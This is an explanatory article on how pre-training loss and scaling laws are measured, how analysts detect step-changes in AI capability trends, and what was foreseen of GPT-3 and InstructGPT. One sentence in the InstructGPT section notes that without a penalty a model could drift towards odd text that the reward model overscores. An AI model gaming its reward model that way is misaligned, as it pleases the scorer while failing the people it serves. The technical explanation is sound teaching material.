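# Pre-training and the Next Step-Change in AI Capabilities: What Can Be Predicted and What Cannot

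## How language models are trained and what training loss measures

Pre-training is the first and largest stage in building a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. During pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and computer code. Models have mostly improved gradually from one release to the next, but a few improvements have been step-changes, meaning that capability rose well above what the earlier trend implied. Scaling up pre-training produced some of these, and reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, brought another. Before a training run begins, developers can forecast the model's average prediction error at the end of pre-training quite accurately, but they have had much less success forecasting what the finished model will be able to do.

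### From raw text to a usable model

A language model processes text in short chunks called tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer word splits into several. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its dataset averaged 1.4 tokens per word.

The network starts with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. It takes in a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next tokens. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the hope that regularities learned from this text will help the model predict text it was not trained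 on. Grammar helps with almost every token, but the next token in a chemistry textbook may depend on chemistry, and the next token in a program may depend on what the program does.

The result is a base model, which is awkward to use because it continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, since lists of questions also occur in its training data. Post-training covers all the training that follows. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good responses and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training program makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answers, such as the result of a calculation or code that must pass tests, and rewards correct ones. This training encourages a long chain of thought, the written working that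 a model produces before its final answer. Each token of working takes computation, so developers can also improve results by using more computing power when the model answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described a system that chooses between a quick reply and longer thinking.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much each stage contributes. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pre-training gives the model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software (the "harness") lets the model apply it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other methods make use of an intelligence that pre-training has already produced. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, gives post-training a more active role. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing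 the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

Pre-training supplies the knowledge and many of the component skills, but what developers do afterwards can account for a large share of measured progress. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models with public parameters whose base models predicted text equally well. Among these models, newer ones still outscored older ones, and scores on a combined index of many benchmarks rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

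### Loss and perplexity

The standard measure of pre-training is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Suppose a model has seen the word "The" and the text continues "kettle began to boil". The calculation, with invented probabilities, is as follows.

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
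|---|---|---|
| kettle | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| began | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| to | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| boil | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Average (the loss) | | 1.151 |

A token to which the model assigned a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the loss, while one with a low probability adds a lot. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here e^1.151, or about 3.16. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 3.16 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, but no predictor achieves that on real text, because writers often have several reasonable ways to continue.

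Researchers normally calculate the loss on held-out text, which is text kept out of the training data. OpenAI, for instance, uses a fixed sample of its own code (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss depends on the choice of text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a different tokenizer treated "to boil" as a single token, and the model gave the whole phrase the same overall probability, the sum of 4.605 would be averaged over three tokens and the loss would rise to 1.54, even though the prediction was no worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists this effect of the tokenizer among the main obstacles to comparing companies by their loss. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, avoided part of the problem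 by dividing by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens.

### Why prediction amounts to compression

Researchers often describe a language model as a compressor. This is almost literally true, because arithmetic coding can use any next-token predictor to store text in fewer bits without losing any of it. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice for the token that actually comes next, then divides that slice the same way. In the example above, "kettle" narrows the interval to a width of 0.1, "began" to 0.025, "to" to 0.02 and "boil" to 0.01. The sender transmits a number inside the final slice, and a receiver with the same model can retrace the slices to recover the text.

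Specifying a slice of width 0.01 takes about 6.64 bits, the negative base-2 logarithm of 0.01. The loss is the same four-token sum, but with natural logarithms and divided by the number of tokens. A model that predicts better leaves a wider slice, which takes fewer bits to specify. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) puts the overhead of arithmetic coding at no more than 2 bits for the whole text, however long it is.

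Conversely, Mazor, Morgan and Pass prove that a good compressor yields an equally good predictor if it preserves order, meaning that texts earlier in dictionary order get earlier codes. Without that condition the result probably fails. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, which much of cryptography relies on), then for some kinds of data an efficient compressor can be perfect while every efficient next-token predictor does badly. This doesn't affect the training of language models, which relies only on the fact that lowering the prediction loss shortens the code.

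Loss is also a good guide to average ability among existing base models. Huang and colleagues tested 31 public models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, coding and mathematics. The fewer bits per character a model needed for fresh text from one of these fields, the higher its average score in that field, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.95.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power. Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, published the first influential set for language models in January 2020. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the shape of the network hardly mattered and that loss fell along smooth power laws, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters, with enough data, cut the loss by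 about 5%.

Their formulas had no floor, although they acknowledged that the trend must level off at some point because language is never fully predictable. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added one. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted the form that most later discussion uses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

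L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, since each token requires about two operations per parameter for the prediction and four for the adjustment.

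The table below applies the formula to round numbers. Each row has ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the row above, so it needs a hundred times the computing power.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Predicted loss | Fall from row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.58 | |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.13 | 0.45 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.91 | 0.22 |
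| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.80 | 0.11 |

Each hundredfold increase lowers the loss by about half as much as the one before. The first reduction is 0.45, and a second of that size would bring the loss to E, which no finite model reaches. The lower rows extrapolate well beyond the evidence, since the largest model used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters.

However, a smaller fall in loss isn't necessarily less valuable. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance to the floor might be the more meaningful quantity, in which case even a small decrease near the floor could improve quality significantly. But nobody knows exactly where the floor is. E is a fitted constant that depends on the text and the tokenizer, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that the numbers behind their own rough estimate of 1.7 per token were highly uncertain.

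The two papers also gave conflicting advice. For a tenfold increase in computing power, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the conflict to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment and normally falls during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every model, so the losses they measured partway through a run were higher than they would have been in a run planned for that length.

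To test the new advice, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same computing budget as the company's earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the ratio minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run often train a smaller one for far longer.

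The Chinchilla result is an example of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that correcting the balance between model size and data alone reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and by a factor of four on the scale of Google's much larger PaLM. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, applies the same idea to capability by measuring how much less computing power newer software needs to match an older benchmark result. This kind of progress limits how far ahead a scaling law can be trusted, because the law's constants are specific to a training method and change when a better one replaces it.

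### What a forecast of loss leaves open

Even an exact forecast of loss can't show which predictions will improve, because loss is an average over every token in the sample. Suppose a better model raises the probability of "boil" in the earlier example from 0.5 to 0.9. The loss falls from 1.15 to 1.00. It would fall by the same amount if the model instead raised the probability of "kettle" from 0.10 to 0.18. The first improvement might reflect a better grasp of what kettles do, and the second a better guess at the topic.

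Gopher and Chinchilla show the same thing on real tests. The formula puts their losses only slightly apart, at about 1.99 and 1.94, and Chinchilla predicted text better in every category of a large mixed collection. Its exam results were much less uniform. It gained 13 points in international law and 9 in high-school biology, but scored lower than Gopher in four subjects: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Some of those reversals may be noise, since all were 5 points or less. The gains still varied widely between subjects, and no one could have predicted from N or D where they would fall.

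The close correlation that Huang and colleagues found does not fill this gap. They compared existing models by their average scores on familiar tests, and they deliberately left out weaker models that had not yet developed the relevant abilities. That excludes the cases of most interest here, the emergent abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) judges the literature on forecasting specific abilities from scale to be less conclusive than the literature on forecasting loss.

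Kaplan and colleagues wrote in the 2020 paper that established the scaling laws that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability, much as steady economic growth doesn't show which technologies are behind it. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on the scale, a remark quoted by Mowshowitz. This sweeping claim would be hard to verify, but anyone who did make such a prediction must have relied on something besides the scaling law, because none of its two inputs and five constants is tied to a particular task.

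## What counts as a step-change and how one is detected afterwards

People use the term "step-change" for at least five kinds of event. A new model may score far above the earlier trend, with progress then continuing at its old pace. Progress may speed up and stay faster. Researchers may find a new method that keeps producing gains as they give it more computing power. A model may become just good enough to be worth using for some job. Or large numbers of people may start using AI within a few months.

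The term "step-change" is clearest when it covers only a jump above the trend and a lasting speed-up, because these are changes in capability itself. A new method may cause either one. A crossed threshold or a surge in use may result from such a change, but both can also happen while capability improves at its usual pace.

### Events that need not coincide

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) examined 38 technological trends, from ship sizes to chess ratings, to judge how likely abrupt progress is in AI. One of its cases is AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and turned much of the field towards deep learning, which has kept improving with scale. Yet AlexNet's error rate was less than ten years ahead of the trend from the contest's previous two years. An important new method can evidently arrive without a huge jump in performance,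 although two years is a short baseline and ten years is a demanding threshold.

Jet engines also changed the trend in land speed records. Soon after the first jet-propelled car, the record began to rise by 164 mph a year instead of 1.8, yet no single record was more than ten years ahead of a linear trend across all of them. Nuclear weapons did produce a jump in the energy released per unit of weight, equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, though the evidence on cost was weak. A technology may therefore bring a jump on one measure but not on another that matters just as much.

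Chess programs crossed an obvious threshold in the late 1990s, when they overtook the human world champion. But the ratings of the best programs contain no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. The programs improved steadily and eventually passed the best human.

Use can surge for reasons that have little to do with a jump in capability. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total, overall growth speeds up even if neither company grows faster. Anthropic's growth also surged, to an annualised 81-fold in the first three months of 2026, but Todd thought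 the company lacked the computing power to sustain that rate.

### Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

A jump of 200 units means nothing without a sense of how fast the series normally moves. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* therefore converts jumps into time:

jump in years = (new value − last value) / (earlier gain per year) − years since the last value

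Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new entry at 800 is a gain of 200 units, or 100 years of progress at that rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, a long pause followed by a catch-up doesn't count as a jump.

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of ten years or more. The researchers called a jump robust if they judged, case by case, that the earlier data formed a clear enough trend for a departure from it to mean much. Only 20 of the 88 were robust, and just ten events produced a robust jump of a century or more. Even these figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them.

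The earlier rate of progress also depends partly on judgement. The researchers decided where each trend began and whether it was linear or exponential, then calculated the average progress between its first and last points. Choosing a different starting year can make the same new entry look much more or less surprising.

Suppose an AI index has been rising by 8 points a year. The best model scores 100, and a year later a new model scores 124. The 24-point gain equals three years of progress at the earlier rate but took only one, so the new model is two years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts would not have recorded a jump this small, but AI developers, who replace their leading models every few months, would consider it enormous.

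### Why recognition needs later models

Several quite different futures are compatible with that score of 124. The table shows the best score in each.

| What has happened | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-off jump, then 8 points a year again | 124 | 132 | 140 |
| A new trend of 24 points a year | 124 | 148 | 172 |
| An early arrival, then a wait for the old trend to catch up | 124 | 124 | 124 |

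The last row could occur if a developer spent far more than usual on one training run and could not increase its spending again for some time. All three rows have the same value for the only new observation, so no statistical method can use it to choose between them. The rows start to differ with the year 2 model. After one surprising gain, AI Impacts generally kept the old trend as its best guess for the future, and it switched to a faster trend only after two in a row.

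### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the bend of April 2024

The closest real equivalent to this invented series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines several dozen benchmarks into a single score. Individual benchmarks are poor guides to long trends, because early models score near zero on them and later models near 100%. The ECI gets round this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together:

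expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a reflects how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit stronger should score 73%, and a model two units stronger 88%. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

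For its first analysis of the trend, which used data from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI kept only the 17 scores that were the highest to date when they appeared. It fitted two connected straight lines, tried 5,000 dates for the bend between them, and got the best fit with 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it. The bent line did better than a single straight line on two standard measures of fit that penalise extra parameters. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data, the bent line did better 90% of the time on one measure and about 80% on the other.

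The size and date of the speed-up are much less certain. The 90% interval for the size runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. Oddly, the whole date interval falls before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

### The analysis of April 2026

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) was a broader test with four metrics. The first was the ECI. The second was the logarithm of the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. The third was an index built from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks, and the fourth came from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

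Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. In the table, t is time and the other letters are constants that the fit determines.

| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new rate, or both |
| Bent line | A single line, or two that meet | At most one change of rate |
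| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Unlimited capability by the date t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve missed the later ones. It then added one more observation, refitted every curve and measured the misses again, repeating this through the series. Its main measure, chosen in advance, was the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) over the six months after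 each cut-off.

Epoch's researchers repeated this with four ways of preparing the data, one of which kept more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. They also left out parts of the data to see whether the ranking of the curves would change.

The reasoning split performed best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started above the line for other models and then improved two to three times as fast, so they brought both a jump and a lasting speed-up. However, several of the steadily accelerating curves also did well on individual metrics. The analysis is therefore better evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up at one particular moment. It also cannot isolate the cause, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written reasoning within the same few months.

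WeirdML was the exception, since a single line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that the test's conditions may be the reason. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and developers have not focused on this kind of setup in their reinforcement learning. The series also contains only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

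The trend on WeirdML is steady but fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the scores into task lengths and finds that these doubled about every five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to nearly 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The lengths themselves are unreliable, because language models estimated how long people would need. But the pace was already about this fast between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before the first reasoning model came out.

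The three metrics that did accelerate draw heavily on mathematics and programming. Answers in both fields can be checked automatically, which suits them to RLVR, and developers have tried to improve their models in these fields. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. Its analysis gives little evidence either way about tasks such as editing a manuscript or managing a project.

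### A modest jump and a much steeper slope

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that ECI scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. On the day o1-preview came out, the fitted lines were at 137.3 for reasoning models and 132.6 for the others. The gap of 4.7 points is about nine months of progress at the earlier rate, far less than the ten years that AI Impacts required. The steeper slope had a much larger effect. By June 2026, the line for reasoning models was about 18 points above where the older line would have been, or nearly three years of progress at the earlier rate.

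These lines also suggest why the first analysis placed the bend so early. The line for reasoning models, extended backwards, meets the other in February 2024, seven months before anyone could use a reasoning model. The first analysis required its two lines to meet, so it could not represent a sudden jump, and a jump in September would have pushed the best-fitting bend back towards the spring. That constraint probably explains the April 2024 date, at least in part, and there may have been no particular event that April.

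### A possible second acceleration in 2026

If progress sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, the new trend would be less than 2 points above the old one after three months. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the highest scorer in the September data, is more than 6 points wide. Even a near-doubling in the rate could therefore take about a year to confirm.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about two months after Claude Opus 4.6, posed exactly this problem. Todd reports that on Anthropic's own version of the ECI the model represented about six months of progress in two. An outside estimate put it on trend on Epoch AI's scale, though a reader pointed out that this estimate merely converted Anthropic's figures. Todd considered four explanations:

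- The result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might be catching up after a period of lagging on the index.
- Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusual amount that it could not keep repeating.
- The model might have learned general skills that would make progress on long tasks accelerate further.
- AI might have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to triple their pace.

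Todd found the first two most plausible and recommended watching the next one or two major releases.

Those releases have not fully settled the matter. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case for an acceleration.

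The ECI, meanwhile, showed no second bend by the summer. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, when the trend for reasoning models was at 162.0, and no later model in the data through mid-August scored higher. Either Anthropic sped up more than the field as a whole, or the two indexes weight different skills.

It can be just as hard to recognise in time that a model has crossed a threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. That conclusion came almost four months later, even though METR had access to a large amount of internal data.

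### Objections to the trend analyses

Whether a series bends depends partly on the scale. AI Impacts counted eleven jumps of at least ten years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships when it assumed linear or exponential growth, and none when it fitted a hyperbolic curve. In the time-horizon data that Epoch AI used, Claude Opus 4.1 has a horizon of 114 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released less than four months later, has one of 289 minutes. That increase is larger in minutes than the whole increase from GPT-2 to Opus 4.1, but it amounts to 1.3 doublings, compared with more than 11 over the earlier period. The ECI has a similar problem, because its formula assumes that certain differences in score represent equal differences in capability.

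A smooth change of scale can bend a straight line but can't create a sudden break, so a real jump or corner should survive any reasonable choice of scale. That test would be decisive if a new model came out every day, but the ECI has gained a new record-holder only every two months or so since September 2024. With so few points, a corner and a gentle curve look much the same.

Another worry is that researchers design benchmarks to separate the models they know. Many tests from 2024 onwards cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. An index that includes these tests may give those skills extra weight and show faster progress, even if ability across all tasks is improving at the same rate as before. METR's time horizon might share this flaw, because its suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the leading models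 were moving from the short set to the longer one at about the time of the apparent acceleration. If it does, the agreement between the two metrics is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

In the ECI's defence, its formula estimates how difficult and how discriminating each benchmark is, so a harder or more discriminating test doesn't automatically raise the scores. The mathematics index also accelerated, which a tilt towards some subjects over others can't explain. But the formula's adjustment works only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, which is doubtful. WeirdML's steady trend doesn't help decide the issue, because one would expect it both from a single test with a fixed design and from a test that developers have neglected. A fixed and varied set of questions from before 2024 would be a cleaner test, but recent models would score close to the maximum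 on most of them.

The analyses also rely on hindsight. Choosing the best of 5,000 possible dates will make random variation look somewhat like a break, and the usual penalties for extra parameters don't fully correct for this search. Testing the curves on later data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The reasoning split depends on a category that the public had not heard of in June 2024, so no forecaster could have used that curve at the first cut-off.

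The best reply comes from scores recorded after the first analysis, whose data ended in December 2025. The top score on the current scale was 155.1 then and 162.5 by June 2026, a rise of 15 points a year. If the period is extended to mid-August, with no new record, the rate falls to 11 points a year. Both rates are above the 8.3 points a year from before the bend, and the first is almost exactly the rate Epoch AI had estimated for the period after it.

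Finally, a smooth overall trend can hide a succession of new methods. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in telecommunications performance, measured as bandwidth multiplied by distance, between 1840 and 2015, although the technology went from the telegraph to optical fibre. The straight line of the ECI since September 2024 may likewise combine several advances, each of which took over as an earlier one slowed. This is not a serious problem for someone who only wants to predict the index, and it may even be a reason for confidence, because a trend that has outlasted several methods doesn't depend on any one of them. But extending the line then assumes that researchers will keep finding new methods at about the same rate, and we can't tell from the line what those methods will be or which tasks they will improve.

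## Three past step-changes and what was foreseen of each

A trend line doesn't show which methods will keep it going. The best evidence of how well people can predict those methods is what they expected before earlier step-changes. Three of these are well documented: scaling up pre-training from GPT-2 to GPT-3, the training on human feedback that led to ChatGPT, and the first reasoning models.

### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

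OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and described GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes, according to the workshop report *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). The design hardly changed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the method as a fairly simple scaling-up of GPT-2's model, data and length of training.

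Developers at the time usually fine-tuned a pre-trained model separately for each task, with thousands of labelled examples or more. Brown and colleagues instead left GPT-3's parameters unchanged and put the examples in the prompt, which they called in-context learning. To get a translation, they would write several English sentences, each followed by its French version, then one more English sentence, and let the model continue. A "zero-shot" prompt contained only an instruction, a "one-shot" prompt added one example, and a "few-shot" prompt usually had between 10 and 100, as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could read at once. The model retained nothing between prompts, so each new prompt had to supply the examples again.

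Next-token prediction can produce this ability because ordinary documents are full of repeated patterns, such as lists, tables and question-and-answer sets. A model that works out the pattern from the first few entries will predict the later ones better.

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes on 300 billion tokens each. The table gives the few-shot scores of five of them, in per cent.

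| Parameters | Adding two-digit numbers | Removing symbols inserted into a word | SAT analogies | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | Reversing a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.1 | 30.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 4.2 | 40.6 | 60.0 | 0.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 11.0 | 51.9 | 63.6 | 0.3 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 27.3 | 53.5 | 66.9 | 0.4 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 67.2 | 65.2 | 73.2 | 0.4 |

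Over a further hundredfold increase in computing power, the loss stayed close to the power law that Kaplan and colleagues had published four months earlier. Nobody could have predicted the results in the table from the loss. Addition went from very poor to perfect, the SuperGLUE average rose slowly, and no model learned to spell words backwards. The models probably had not memorised the arithmetic. Only 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition problems appeared in the training data, and the wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1.

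It is less clear how much the models learned from the examples. nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who had been an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, questioned what a fiftieth example of addition could add to the first forty-nine. The results support this doubt, since the 13-billion-parameter model did better at two-digit addition with one example (73%) than with fifty (55.5%). For addition, the model may have used the examples only to identify which of its existing skills to apply. On a stranger task, removing inserted symbols, the largest model improved from 8% with no examples to 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Brown and colleagues thought such artificial tasks were the most likely to involve real learning from the prompt, but left the general question open.

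Before GPT-3, researchers disagreed about whether enlarging text models would accomplish much. *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) argued that a model cannot learn what words mean from text alone, and would also need perception, physical action and social contact. One of its examples was LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. Models with 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion parameters had all scored below 68%, within a few points of each other. An early version of the paper, quoted by Brown and colleagues in the GPT-3 paper, concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 then scored 76% without examples in its prompt and 86% with them. In a revised version, Bisk and colleagues called the 8-point gain impressive but stressed that 25% of the test remained unsolved. That was true only of the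 score without examples, since GPT-3 left less than 14% unsolved when given them.

They also predicted, more specifically, that even a system trained on endless video would probably be unable to say whether a ceramic plate or a paper one makes the better frisbee, because it had never thrown anything. Chatbots without bodies now routinely handle questions like this.

People who believed in scaling were right to expect larger models to improve, but GPT-3 surprised them too. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that intelligence may need little more than simple neural networks, varied data and enormous computing power. Yet Branwen admits expecting a model nearer 100 billion parameters and thinking that returns were already falling. The essay calls GPT-3's in-context learning unpredicted and says the standard language benchmarks gave no reason to expect its jokes and poems. Brown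 and colleagues came closest to a forecast. They reasoned that if loss improved smoothly with scale, in-context learning might improve strongly as well, and they built the model partly to find out. But they made no numerical forecasts for individual tasks. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* later tried to project the scores of still larger models, but it had to start from Brown and colleagues' results for eight model sizes.

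Most people took some months to regard GPT-3 as a step-change. In May 2020 nostalgebraist called the paper disappointing, arguing that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2 and that everyone already knew bigger models were better. On many tests, the few-shot scores seemed to be levelling off well below those of fine-tuned models. Looking at the same curves, a reader replied that the GPT-2 paper had in effect made a prediction about scale, which OpenAI had now confirmed. Opinion shifted once people outside OpenAI could try the model. According to Branwen's follow-up essay, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, by the end of the year GPT-3's writing had been impressing users for months, the paper had won a best-paper award, and researchers were saying the result had been obvious all along.

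Some critics were still unconvinced. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) tested the model on short stories that required common sense and found mistakes in every kind of reasoning they tried. They concluded that more data had made the model more fluent but no more trustworthy.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the person died. When they turned the story into a multiple-choice question with a long introduction about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". Marcus and Davis argued that even if the model had the knowledge all along, this is little use if nobody can tell beforehand which wording will work.

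OpenAI's next important method reduced the dependence on wording. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the architecture of GPT-3 and trained the resulting models, called InstructGPT, in three stages:

1. People wrote good responses to a sample of prompts, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. People ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the responses that people preferred.
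3. The language model wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely.

The reward model assumes that a person will prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If the scores are equal the probability is 50%, and if response 1 scores one unit higher it is 73%. Training sets the scores so that these probabilities fit the human rankings as well as possible. The third stage then maximises

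r − β ln(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability that the current model gives to its response, p₀ is the probability that the model from the first stage gives to the same response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd text that the reward model scores too highly.

On prompts from OpenAI's customers, people preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time.

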